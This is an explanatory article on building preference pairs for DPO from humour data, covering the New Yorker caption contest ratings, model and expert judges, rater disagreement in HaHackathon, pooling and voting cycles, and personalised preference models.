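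OpenAI recommends running SFT on some of the preferred answers before DPO, saying that DPO then has less to change and training is more stable. Rafailov and colleagues gave a related reason for cases where the pairs come from another model, which is that SFT on the chosen answers brings the reference model closer to the text in those pairs. But Geng and colleagues' results suggest that SFT can do harm when the preferred answers are worse than what the model already writes, which is a real possibility if a strong current model trains on an old collection of jokes. SFT also doesn't prevent likelihood displacement, since Razin and colleagues ran it first in their one-word experiments and the chosen answers still lost probability.

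The advice on beta also needs testing on each task. OpenAI allows values from 0 to 2 and suggests starting around 1, yet its example uses 0.1. Pan and colleagues report that values from 0.03 to 0.1 are common.

OpenAI is now closing the service that this advice was written for. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and remaining active customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which is scheduled for January 14, 2027 for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Developers can still run DPO on any model whose weights they can download, and Lambert's version of the loss takes four lines of code.

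## The New Yorker caption contest: reader ratings turned into pairs

Every week, *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. Readers send in more than 6,000 captions, the editors pick three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. Visitors to a separate website also rate how funny the captions are. In *Humor in AI* (2024), Zhang, Jain and colleagues released eight years of these ratings and used them to train a language model with DPO. Their collection covers 365 contests, 2.2 million captions and 284 million ratings. A later thesis from Chalmers University also uses these captions for training.

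A visitor to the website sees the cartoon with one caption and clicks "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny", which count as 1, 2 and 3. Another caption then appears under the same cartoon. Because readers score captions one at a time, Zhang and colleagues had to derive every preference pair from those scores. Direct comparisons of captions exist on a smaller scale. For *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged which of several captions was funnier, and the website's documentation, nextml's *Crowdsourcing interface*, includes a question about which of two captions is funnier.

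A three-point scale is crude, and some readers are harsher than others, but the number of ratings in this contest makes up for much of both problems. Many people rate each caption, and the website chooses which captions they see, so harsh and generous readers should largely balance out.

### Why the best captions get the most ratings

The website collects 500,000 to a million ratings a week for about 7,000 captions, most of which have no chance of winning. To avoid wasting ratings on them, it uses a bandit algorithm, which divides ratings between captions that have few so far and captions that have scored well. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts must likewise divide their coins between trying new machines and playing the ones that have paid well.

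*A KL-LUCB Bandit Algorithm for Large-Scale Crowdsourcing* (2017) presents an algorithm of this kind and tests it on contest data. The algorithm calculates a range of plausible values for each caption's true average rating, and the range narrows as ratings come in. It then collects more ratings for the current leader whose range reaches lowest and the challenger whose range reaches highest, because these two are the most likely to be in the wrong group. A caption whose whole range lies below the leaders' ranges gets few further ratings.

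As a result, captions in the top 5% have about 821 ratings each in the data of Zhang and colleagues, while those in the bottom half have about 85. If readers had rated all captions equally often, each would have about 129. The top 5% receive roughly as many ratings in total as the bottom half. One contest in December 2018 instead showed readers captions chosen at random. According to *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019), each of its 9,061 captions appeared about 155 times.

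The bandit algorithm is good at finding the winner, but it distorts the other averages. If ten readers in a row happen to dislike a good caption, the algorithm mostly stops showing it, so its average stays too low. A bad caption that starts with ten lucky ratings gets many more, which correct its average. The documentation for NEXT, the software that collects the ratings, describes randomly collected data as unbiased and adaptively collected data as biased. Some of the rejected captions in the DPO pairs may therefore be better than their ratings suggest.

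### From averages to pairs

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, so both captions in a pair must belong to the same cartoon. Ratings would also be hard to compare across cartoons, because a fixed cutoff for a good caption can accept many in one contest and almost none in the next. *Finding All ε-Good Arms in Stochastic Bandits* (2020) describes two consecutive contests from March 2016. In the first, only 8 captions were rated within 20% of the best, compared with 187 in the second. Yet 3% of captions averaged at least 1.5 in the first contest, and fewer than 0.1% did in the second.

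Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if the two average ratings differed by at least three combined standard deviations. The standard deviation here is how far a caption's average would typically move if a different set of readers had rated it. It shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. The following example applies the rule to two captions with invented but plausible ratings.

| | Unfunny | Somewhat funny | Funny | Average | Number of ratings |
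|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.5 | 821 |
| Caption B | 75% | 20% | 5% | 1.3 | 85 |

The standard deviation of A's average is 0.023 and that of B's is 0.060. Their combined standard deviation, usually calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares, is 0.065. The gap of 0.2 is 3.1 times as large, so this pair goes into the training data with A as the chosen caption. If A also had only 85 ratings, the same gap would be 2.1 times the combined standard deviation, and the rule would drop the pair.

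The rule's main benefit is that chance puts few pairs in the wrong order. If two captions were equally funny, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 370 pairs. The rule therefore avoids much of the trouble caused by making judges choose between equally good options.

The rule also discards many real differences, especially among weak captions, which have fewer ratings. With the spreads in the table, two captions with 821 ratings each need to differ by only about 0.09 to form a pair, while two with 85 ratings each need to differ by about 0.28. The lower threshold among strong captions suits a developer who wants to teach a model the difference between a good caption and a very good one, though a strong caption and a clearly weaker one still form a pair most easily.

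A pair can pass the three-standard-deviation rule even when readers disagree about which caption is funnier. If we draw one rating of A and one of B at random from the table, A's is higher 32% of the time, B's is higher 16.5% of the time, and the rest are ties. Excluding ties, B's is higher about a third of the time. The rule makes it nearly certain that A has the higher average, but it doesn't show that nearly all readers prefer A. DPO treats the pair as if readers had been unanimous. Entering the pair several times, with A as the chosen caption in two thirds of the entries, would preserve the readers' disagreement.

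### Training Mistral-7B to write captions

In their training experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of getting captions from Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In the zero-shot condition, the model wrote captions without any training on the contest. SFT trained it to imitate contest captions. Best-of-N sampling generated N captions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, without changing the model's weights. The other two methods were RLHF and DPO.

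DPO did better than RLHF, but its captions won only about one in ten comparisons against the top human captions. Zhang and colleagues took the experiment as evidence that both methods have trouble with creative work.

One plausible reason for DPO's advantage is that RLHF has an extra step where errors can enter. Its reward model learns from captions that people wrote, then scores captions that Mistral-7B writes, which may fail in ways that no contestant's caption did. Whenever the reward model scores a bad caption highly, RLHF trains the language model to write more like it. Best-of-N sampling also relies on the reward model, but only to choose among captions that the language model would have written anyway. DPO trains directly on captions that readers rated. This result seems to conflict with the argument by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that a separate reward model protects RLHF from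 overconfidence. The two can both be right if, on captions, the reward model's errors outweighed the benefit of that protection.

The 10% win rate partly reflects how strong the competing captions were. The ten best captions in a contest with 6,000 entries are the top 0.2%, and most entrants would also lose to them nearly every time. Still, training on thousands of good examples and millions of ratings did not bring the model close to the best human writers.

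The model captions Zhang and colleagues show suggest what was missing, though they come from larger models. For a cartoon of aliens at a shopping mall, one of the ten best human captions was "Oh sure, now you look at a map." GPT-4o wrote "We travel light-years, and we still need directions." Both are jokes about aliens getting lost, but the human caption also implies a long journey, an argument along the way and a companion who refused to ask for help. It leaves readers to work that out, while GPT-4o's caption spells out the joke. Zhang and colleagues also found that models missed details in the drawings and tended to coin phrases such as "Black Hole Friday".

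Models also repeated themselves. In one model's set of ten captions, three had the same form, including "He calls it surfing, I call it stubborn resistance" and "He calls it surfing, I call it acquiescing." Another two began with "At least". A win rate based on single captions would not reveal the repetition, because each of these lines might do reasonably well alone.

### Who can tell which captions are better?

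Comparing thousands of captions by hand is slow, so Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge. They could test a judge by giving it captions that readers had already ranked and checking how often it picked the higher-ranked ones. GPT-4 was mediocre at this when it compared single captions. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that when one caption came from the top ten and the other from ranks 1000 to 1009, the best models, including versions of GPT-4, had reached only about 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

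Zhang and colleagues therefore introduced group comparison, in which the judge sees ten captions from one source and ten from another for the same cartoon and decides which group is funnier. This helps mostly because a judge's mistakes on different captions, if independent, partly cancel out over ten captions. In Thurstone's model, a judge who is right on about 67% of single pairs would be right on about 92% of groups. Group comparison also makes repetition easy to see. However, it is a poor test of whether a writer can produce one brilliant caption among nine bad ones, which is what wins the contest.

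A judge's errors don't cancel out when they all go in the same direction. GPT-4 Turbo seems to have made this kind of error with captions by Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, rating them much more highly than the human expert did. The expert, a former cartoon editor of *The New Yorker*, preferred Claude's captions to the top human ones only 1.6% of the time. When tested on captions that readers had ranked, the expert chose the higher-ranked ones 94% of the time, so an eccentric sense of humour doesn't explain the low opinion of Claude's captions. If GPT-4 overrated Mistral-7B's captions by as much, a win rate based on GPT-4's judgments is too high.

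Zhang and colleagues also hired crowd workers through the website Prolific. Individuals are poor at predicting the contest's ranking, even though ordinary readers produced it. In a later study by researchers at Koç University in Istanbul, 21 volunteers who weren't comedy professionals identified the higher-ranked caption only 54.7% of the time, even when the other caption was about a thousand places lower. A ranking based on hundreds of opinions can be stable when no single opinion predicts it well, as the example of captions A and B shows. A developer who replaced the contest's ratings with one crowd worker's choice per pair would get much noisier data.

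### Training a better judge

Zhou and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original data set, tried to close the gap between models and experts at ranking captions, but did not train a model to write them. They used 20 pairs of captions from each of 379 contests and set aside 100 contests for testing. Half of the pairs matched a top-ten caption with one ranked 1000 to 1009. The other half matched a caption ranked 30 to 39 with one ranked 300 to 309. These pairs are much harder to rank because both captions are competent.

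They first checked the information the model was given about each cartoon. GPT-4o worked from written descriptions. It had also produced the existing descriptions, and 23.5% of them contained errors. One described a turtle facing a snake, when the cartoon showed two snakes, one of them swallowing an animal. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations of why each caption was funny helped when OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview wrote them (76%), but not when GPT-4o did (71%).

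They then tried to bring the model's judgements closer to the readers' by giving it personas. They wrote nine, including a lawyer in her fifties who had grown up with the magazine, a literature student and Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest. The best result was 76.5%, from GPT-4o with the lawyer persona, compared with 73.5% without a persona. That test had only 200 pairs, so a three-point difference is about what chance would produce. Giving GPT-4o the Mankoff persona made no difference, and OpenAI's o3-mini did worse with every persona than with none. On the full test set, GPT-4o with the best persona, examples and explanations scored only 67.3%.

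Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs from the other 279 contests did work. The model learned to answer "A" or "B" according to which caption readers had ranked higher.

| Judge | Top 10 against ranks 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| o1, prompted | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned, with explanations | 82.4% | 63.2% |
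| Average of five experts | 78% | 61.6% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The fine-tuned model did better than the average expert but not as well as the best, Mankoff. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the experts judged only 100 pairs and saw the cartoons themselves, while the model read descriptions. More importantly, the model had trained on thousands of choices by the magazine's readers, while the experts were asked to pick the funnier caption, not the one readers would prefer. Matching experts on this test therefore means predicting readers' preferences as well as experts do.

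The experts didn't agree much with one another either. Two of them chose the same caption 77% of the time on the easier pairs and 68% on the harder ones (Fleiss' kappa of 0.36 and 0.23). The fine-tuned model's 63.2% on the harder pairs is therefore not far from what people with decades of experience can do.

The gap between personas and fine-tuning is strong evidence for collecting preference data. GPT-4o learned something about these readers from a few thousand pairs that it did not get from a description of them. The pairs were also fairly cheap to use, since all the experiments cost about $4,000 in total, although collecting the ratings took eight years.

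Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) judged that choosing between two captions had become too easy, because GPT-4 Turbo scored about 70%. In their harder version, part of *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a model must find the one top-ten caption in a list where the others ranked 1000 to 1009.

### Readers' taste and editors' taste

*Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* by Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) trains models to reason about a cartoon before choosing a caption. Mankoff is a co-author of this study too. On 4 December 2026, The Daily Cartoonist's *Can AI Be Taught Gag Writing?* reported that the study's model, from Koç University, was right 76.1% of the time when predicting which captions people prefer, compared with 65.6% for non-expert humans.

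The method follows the theory that a joke sets up an incongruity and then resolves it. In one cartoon, the incongruity is a giant amoeba in an aeroplane seat. The winning caption resolves it with an ordinary passenger's complaint: "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats."

The training has three stages. The model is first trained on 6.3 million tokens of text, most of it from podcasts, books and commentaries on caption writing. Next comes SFT on 5,163 worked examples of reasoning, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote, GPT-4o rephrased and people checked. The last stage is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a score, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. Choosing the right caption counts for 40% of the score. The rest depends on the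 format of the answer and on a small judge model's rating of its reasoning.

Vural and colleagues can use this method because choosing between two captions has a right answer, the one people preferred. Using the same pairs to train a model to write captions requires something like DPO or a reward model, because there is no single right caption to write.

The headline result of 76.1% depends heavily on where the pairs came from. It is for pairs built from the contest's finalists, which the magazine's editors choose. Vural and colleagues also tested their largest model on pairs built from readers' rankings, similar to those of Zhou and colleagues.

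| | Pairs built from finalists | Top 10 against ranks 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 against 300–309 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 55.6% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| After training | 76.1% | 62.6% | 50.9% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 62.9% | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| Non-experts | 65.6% | 54.7% | 52.3% |
| Expert | 100% | 60% | 40% |

On the readers' rankings, the trained model did worse than o3, a general model from 2025, and on the hardest pairs it did no better than guessing. A year earlier, Zhou and colleagues had fine-tuned GPT-4o on reader rankings, and it got 82.4% and 63.2% on very similar pairs. The Koç model therefore improves on earlier models at predicting one kind of preference, but not at predicting what readers find funny.

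The human figures should also be read with caution, because the non-experts were graduate students from the researchers' own group, who answered 15 questions per task, and the expert was a member of the research team. The researchers compared weightings of the score on the same tests they report, so some of the final result may come from choosing the weighting that happened to suit those tests. For the smallest model, the chosen weighting got 64.4% on the finalist pairs, and an equal weighting got 59.7%.

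The expert's row is the most interesting for anyone building preference pairs, because the expert identified every caption in the finalist pairs correctly but agreed with readers on only 60% of pairs about a thousand places apart. Vural and colleagues attribute this to experts valuing originality and craft, while the crowd prefers more accessible jokes. The five experts in the earlier study agreed with readers more often, so one expert's score shouldn't be given too much weight. *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022), whose version of the ranking task Zhou and colleagues adopted, had already evaluated the editors' preferences separately from the crowd's.

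A developer has to pick one of these audiences, because pairs built from their judgements can contradict each other. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats the editors' choices, rather than crowd ratings, as the truth about humour. For each contest, its good examples are the three finalists, and its bad examples include the 20 captions that readers rated highest among those the editors passed over. Most of those 20 captions would be chosen answers in pairs built by the method of Zhang and colleagues, but here they are rejected answers. DPO would therefore train a model towards them in one case and away from them in the other.

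### From judging captions to writing them

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a good judge could improve a writer, for example by picking the best of many captions that a model generates, but they did not test this. The idea is promising, but a judge that is right 82% of the time about captions ranked a thousand places apart may be much less useful for choosing among ten similar captions from one model. Its 63.2% accuracy on closer pairs is probably a better guide to how well it would choose.

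Vural and colleagues trained their model only to choose captions, but they also asked it to write some. For a cartoon of a fairy with a plunger hovering over a bed, the original model wrote "Just a little bedtime maintenance to keep your dreams flowing smoothly!" The trained model wrote "Sorry, I can't grant wishes—just unclog drains." The trained model's caption is shorter and sounds more like something a person would say, but it still spells out the contrast in the drawing, much as GPT-4o's caption did for the lost aliens. These examples were selected and have no reader ratings.

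Prompting can also improve a model's captions, without training on preference pairs. *On the Wings of Imagination* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this by having GPT-4o play several roles that build a joke step by step according to a theory of humour. The system beat seven others on two sets of contest cartoons, by an average of 8.6% when each system had one attempt and 5.9% when it had five.

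## HaHackathon: what rater disagreement does to training

A preference pair records one winner, even when the people who judged it disagreed. HaHackathon, a 2021 research competition, gives an idea of how much raters can disagree. Its organisers had about 20 people rate each text and asked competitors to predict which jokes would divide the raters. The competition predates DPO, and the entrants only judged jokes, but a developer could build preference pairs from ratings like these.

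In *SemEval-2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 texts: 8,000 tweets from comic and serious accounts, and 2,000 jokes that had appeared on Reddit, half of them aimed at common targets of hate speech. Five people in each of four age groups (18–25, 26–40, 41–55 and 56–70) rated each text. All were American citizens and native English speakers. Raters first decided whether the text was meant to be funny. If so, they rated it from 1 to 5 or chose "I don't get it", which counted as 0. They also rated how offensive the text was.

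| Judgement | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|
| Is it meant to be funny? | 0.736 |
| How offensive is it? | 0.518 |
| How funny is it? | 0.124 |

HaHackathon's raters agreed fairly well on whether a text was a joke but hardly at all on how funny it was. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017) found a similar pattern. Agreement among its eleven most active raters was 0.63 on whether a tweet was humorous and 0.26 on how funny it was. Some of this disagreement arises only because some raters score more harshly than others, and comparisons would remove that part. When three evaluators and a model judge compared jokes for *HumorGen* (2026), their agreement was 0.412. HaHackathon's agreement of 0.124 on funniness therefore probably makes people's tastes look more different than they are.

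Ratings of a single joke varied far more than the average ratings of different jokes. *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 7* (2021), a competitor's report, gives the averages a standard deviation of 0.56. Within a typical joke, the standard deviation was about 1.34. If ratings follow a normal curve and we draw one at random for each of two jokes whose averages differ by 0.56, the joke with the higher average gets the higher rating only about 62% of the time. More than a third of training pairs built this way would have the joke with the lower average as the chosen answer.

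### Predicting which jokes divide people

The competitors were good at recognising jokes, and the best team was right 98.2% of the time. Predicting how funny people found them was much harder. The winning team's root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 0.496 points. Predicting the overall average for every joke would have given an error of about 0.56. Nobody could have reduced the error to zero, because an average of 20 such ratings would change by about 0.3 with a different set of raters.

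For the controversy task, Meaney and colleagues called a joke controversial if the variance of its ratings exceeded 1.79, the median variance in the training data. They ranked teams by F1, which combines the share of a team's "controversial" labels that were right with the share of controversial jokes it found.

| Method | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best team | 0.630 | 49.4% |
| Calling every joke controversial | 0.624 | 45.4% |
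| Calling no joke controversial | 0 | 54.6% |

Five teams had exactly the scores they would have got by calling every joke controversial. The third-place team called a joke controversial if its predicted rating was at least 3.

The label itself was part of the problem, because many jokes fall close to the median cutoff and a variance calculated from 20 ratings could easily shift by half a point with other raters. Chance therefore decided whether many jokes were labelled controversial. The variance also doesn't distinguish a joke that one group loves and another hates from one that gets scattered ratings for no clear reason. Newer models than the competitors used would face the same noise in the labels.

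Competitors also had to predict disagreement from the text alone. The organisers recorded the raters' age and gender but did not release this data for the competition.

### Which groups disagree?

Meaney (2020), in *Crossing the Line*, had already criticised humour competitions for averaging everyone's ratings. Meaney argued that whether people find a text humorous depends partly on demographic factors, so researchers should record these factors and group ratings by them. Meaney also proposed a label for offensive jokes, partly to capture differences between generations.

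Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2022) analysed the HaHackathon ratings by age and gender in *Don't Take it Personally* and found real but small differences. Men's average ratings were higher than women's in 53% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Raters aged 26 to 40 gave the highest ratings. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they recognised that a text was a joke.

If one group rates every joke slightly higher, the preference pairs don't change. They change when groups rank jokes differently, and offence can cause this. Women gave lower humour ratings to jokes they found generally offensive, while men's humour ratings had almost no relation to general offence. The link between offence and lower humour ratings also grew stronger with age.

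Two of the jokes that most divided men and women over offence show how such disagreement could affect training data. One, in which "blind" turns out to be a verb, averaged 2.0 for funniness among men and 1.3 among women. Another, set outside a gay bar, averaged 1.6 among men and 2.6 among women. If a developer paired these jokes, the first would be the chosen answer under the men's ratings and the rejected one under the women's. These are extreme examples with only about ten raters of each gender, and for most jokes, knowing a rater's gender would do little to help predict their rating.

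HaHackathon can't show how humour differs between cultures, because its organisers used American texts and American raters to avoid such differences. For *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) had data on players' countries, as well as their gender, race and politics. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rounds of Cards Against Humanity, a game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of the cards available. The models chose from ten cards and matched the human player's choice 13% to 18% of the time. Random guessing would match it 10% of the time, and always picking the most popular card would match it 19% of the time.

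Fettach and colleagues found no clear difference in how well the models matched different groups, but they had demographic data for at most 824 players, too few to detect small differences. Their test also does not show whether the groups have different tastes, because a model that predicts everyone badly can do equally badly for groups that disagree.

### What pooling does to two audiences

Suppose 60% of raters prefer puns to dark jokes and choose the pun nine times in ten. The other 40% have the reverse taste and choose the dark joke nine times in ten. If a developer pools their choices, the share of comparisons that puns win is

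0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The pooled data look as if every rater mildly prefers puns, though none does. The Bradley–Terry model converts odds of 58 to 42, or 1.38, into a strength gap of log(1.38) = 0.32.

DPO's ideal solution multiplies the reference model's odds of writing a pun rather than a dark joke by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.1, that is e^3.2, or about 25, which is the same as raising the original preference odds of 1.38 to the tenth power. A narrow majority among raters therefore becomes near-uniform output. A reference model that wrote puns and dark jokes equally often would end up writing 96% puns.

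| Beta | Odds of a pun multiplied by | Puns, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 636 | 99.8% |

Real training usually stops before it reaches the ideal solution, so the result may be less extreme. It may be more extreme if the reference model already favours puns. If 80% of the reference model's outputs are puns and beta is 0.1, the ideal solution produces 99% puns.

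Raising beta to 1 keeps many of the dark jokes, but also many feeble ones. Suppose good jokes make up 1% of the model's output before training, and everyone prefers them to its feeble jokes nine times in ten. In the ideal solution, good jokes make up practically all of the output with beta at 0.1, but only 8% with beta at 1. Beta applies equally to differences in quality and differences in taste, so a developer can't use it to remove the feeble jokes while keeping both audiences' favourites.

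The IPO loss of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues does not avoid this trade-off. With beta at 0.1, its ideal solution for the same two audiences has 69% puns, compared with 96% for DPO, but DPO also gives 69% when beta is 0.4.

Whether 96% puns is a bad result depends on how people use the model. If it tells each person one joke and knows nothing about them, always telling a pun is the best policy, because 60% of people prefer puns. A mixture of 58% puns and 42% dark jokes gives only 52% of people the kind they prefer. Near-uniform output is a bigger problem when someone asks for ten different jokes, or when the same 40% of users get the wrong kind every day. A larger beta would help someone who wants variety, but the model needs information about the user to give both audiences what they like.

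Pooled choices, like single ones, don't record how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if raters compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry score fitted to their pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. A joke can therefore come first even if a minority finds it hurtful. DPO minimises the same kind of loss, so its implied reward has the same weakness.

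### When majority preferences form a cycle

With three audiences, there may be no overall favourite. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses the Condorcet paradox, a classic example from voting theory. Here it is with three jokes and three audiences of equal size.

| Audience | Favourite | Second choice | Least favourite |
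|---|---|---|---|
| Pun lovers | Pun | Dark joke | Absurd joke |
| Dark-humour lovers | Dark joke | Absurd joke | Pun |
| Absurdists | Absurd joke | Pun | Dark joke |

Pun lovers and absurdists prefer the pun to the dark joke, so the pun wins two thirds of those comparisons. The dark joke beats the absurd joke by the same margin, and the absurd joke beats the pun. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. No set of funniness scores can represent that cycle, because the pun would have to score higher than the dark joke, the dark joke higher than the absurd joke, and the absurd joke higher than the pun.

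If the data contain all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives the jokes equal strengths and predicts 50% for every comparison. DPO would then not push the model to tell any of the jokes more or less often, even though one joke in each pair is more popular than the other.

The model's prediction gets worse if one pair is left out. Suppose raters compare the pun with the dark joke and the dark joke with the absurd joke, but never the pun with the absurd joke. Raters prefer the pun to the dark joke by 2 to 1, and the dark joke to the absurd joke by 2 to 1. The model multiplies these odds to get 4 to 1, so it predicts that the pun beats the absurd joke 80% of the time. The pun actually wins only 33% of the time.

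Liu and colleagues prove that a score can reproduce every majority preference only if there are no such cycles. They estimate that with three answers, about 6% of the possible mixtures of rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty, provided people's rankings contain enough randomness. However, a single cycle among thousands of jokes may affect very few pairs, so it may do little harm to DPO. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how often cycles occur in real joke preferences.

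One way to handle cycles is to do without a score. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced, trains a model to estimate the chance that one answer beats another. It then trains two language models against each other, each to write answers that people would prefer to the other's. In the three-audience example, the best strategy is to tell each joke a third of the time, because a player who favoured one joke would lose to a player who told the joke that beats it.

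This method wouldn't help the 40% who like dark jokes in the two-audience example. Liu and colleagues prove that when one answer beats every other by a majority, and there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the best strategy is to give only that answer. Puns win 58% of their comparisons with dark jokes, so the model would tell only puns. With many jokes of both kinds, it might vary its puns, but telling dark jokes still wouldn't improve its win rate.

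### Training for more than one audience

The most direct remedy is to train a separate model for each audience. Each model then learns from people who agree nine times in ten, and the two audiences' choices no longer cancel out. The developer must know who made each choice, which a data set that stores only the chosen and rejected jokes doesn't record. Splitting the data also leaves fewer pairs for each model.

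*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can learn one person's taste in creative writing. Sixty readers each read 100 pairs of short passages, mostly fiction and poetry, and chose one passage from each pair. Three readers judged each pair, and their agreement was low (an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.14). A small model trained on 90 of one reader's choices predicted the rest with 75.8% accuracy. The same kind of model, trained on the majority choices of all the readers, predicted majority choices with 67.7% accuracy.

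The comparison overstates how well the personal models did, because Chung and colleagues tested each one on at most ten pairs at a time, checked its accuracy after each of ten passes through the training data and reported the best result. If a model guessed at random after every pass, its best score would average about 74% on ten pairs, compared with about 55% on the roughly 200 pairs in the pooled models' test sets. Successive versions of a real model give similar answers, so the actual boost is smaller, but it could still account for much of the difference between the personal and pooled models.

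Asking readers about their tastes was less useful than observing their choices. Chung and colleagues also gave models the readers' demographics and stated reading preferences, but this did not reliably improve predictions. The result fits the small age and gender differences in HaHackathon and suggests that developers should record which rater made each choice, even when they have demographic data.

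A developer who can't train a separate model for each person could group people by their choices. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reports two groups of readers. One consisted mainly of non-experts who valued readability, and the other mainly of experts who cared more about themes and rhetorical variety. The grouping used the readers' judgements but no information about their expertise. The readers came from several data sets, so differences between the texts they judged may explain part of the split.

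Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy for cases where nobody recorded who made each choice. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. In one version, answer A has a mean score μ_A and a spread σ_A, and the chance that it beats B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

This is Thurstone's formula with a separate spread for each answer. A wide spread suggests that something missing from the data, such as the rater's taste, affects how people judge the answer.

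They tested the method on chatbot answers that raters had compared for either helpfulness or harmlessness. The statistic r² measures the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than hidden differences in how people judged them. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but fell to 0.53 when the two were mixed. The drop revealed the mixture even though the model's training data didn't show whether each rater had judged helpfulness or harmlessness.

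For jokes, this method would be more useful for finding divisive material than for deciding what to do with it, because a wide spread of scores doesn't show who likes a joke. Siththaranjan and colleagues also suggest favouring answers that score well even at the low end of their distribution. A model trained this way to write jokes would probably avoid both the best dark jokes and the riskiest puns, since jokes that some people love and others hate score badly at the low end.

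Conditioning keeps a single model but tells it whose taste to follow. In the two-audience example, "write a joke for someone who likes dark humour" and "write a joke for someone who likes puns" become different prompts, so DPO can learn a different gap for each. *You Are What You Annotate* (2023) used an early form of this idea to predict raters' labels. It learned a list of numbers for each rater and added that list to the model's input. Chung and colleagues describe newer versions that extend DPO. One gives the language model a similar list for each user, and another puts a few of the user's earlier choices in the prompt. They note that much of this work relied on synthetic data because researchers lacked preferences from real users.

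*Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) uses rejected answers too. A language model infers what sort of person would prefer each answer in a pair, and training uses these descriptions to personalise the model. A dark joke that lost to a pun can then be a good example for someone with a darker sense of humour. The descriptions are guesses, however, and may be wrong about why someone liked a joke.

The most relevant recent test for humour is *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (Winter and Lakhany, 2026), which had Claude Opus 4.5 predict which of two cards GPT-4o would pick as funnier. It used 147 test cases in which the two models consistently preferred different cards.

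| What Claude was told | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Pick the funnier card | 0.7% |
| Pick the card the judge would prefer | 19.0% |
| The judge is GPT-4o | 25.9% |
| 97 of GPT-4o's earlier choices | 72.8% |
| The same choices with GPT-4o's reasons | 82.3% |

Naming the judge helped only a little, just as persona prompts did little for caption ranking. Examples of the judge's choices helped far more, and including reasons for those choices added another 9.5 points. This result supports asking raters to write a sentence about why they chose a joke.

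The design may make the task easier than it looks. The two models disagreed in every example and every test case, so Claude could have scored 99.3% by always choosing the card it found less funny. The test cases also reused the 32 answer cards from the examples, so Claude could have learned which cards GPT-4o liked without learning much about its sense of humour. Five examples of a human reader's choices helped much less in the experiment by Chung and colleagues, where OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 correctly predicted only about 55% to 56% of the reader's other choices.

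## Humor Arena and MWAHAHA: comparisons tested against scores

Developers can also use preference data for best-of-N sampling, which picks from many jokes without changing the model that wrote them. Tikhonov and Ivanov built one such system, lmfaoooo, and entered it in MWAHAHA, a 2026 competition in which people voted on machine-written jokes. They also found that describing two jokes side by side predicted which one people prefer much better than scoring each joke alone. In the competition, though, lmfaoooo did no better than a simple prompt to an ordinary model.

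### Two jokes, four answers

Part of the training data came from a website that Ivanov and Tikhonov (2025) describe in *Humor Arena*. Visitors see two short jokes by unnamed language models and choose between them. The released data contain 2,543 comparisons from 391 sessions, an average of 6.5 per session.

Visitors can answer that joke A is better, joke B is better, both are good or both are bad. Tikhonov and Ivanov trained only on the answers that named a winner. Some evidence supports ignoring draws when the goal is a ranking. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) reports that, on three sets of votes, rating systems predicted the votes 1% to 3% better when they ignored draws. Draws depended more on how easy or subjective the question was than on how close the two models were in rating.

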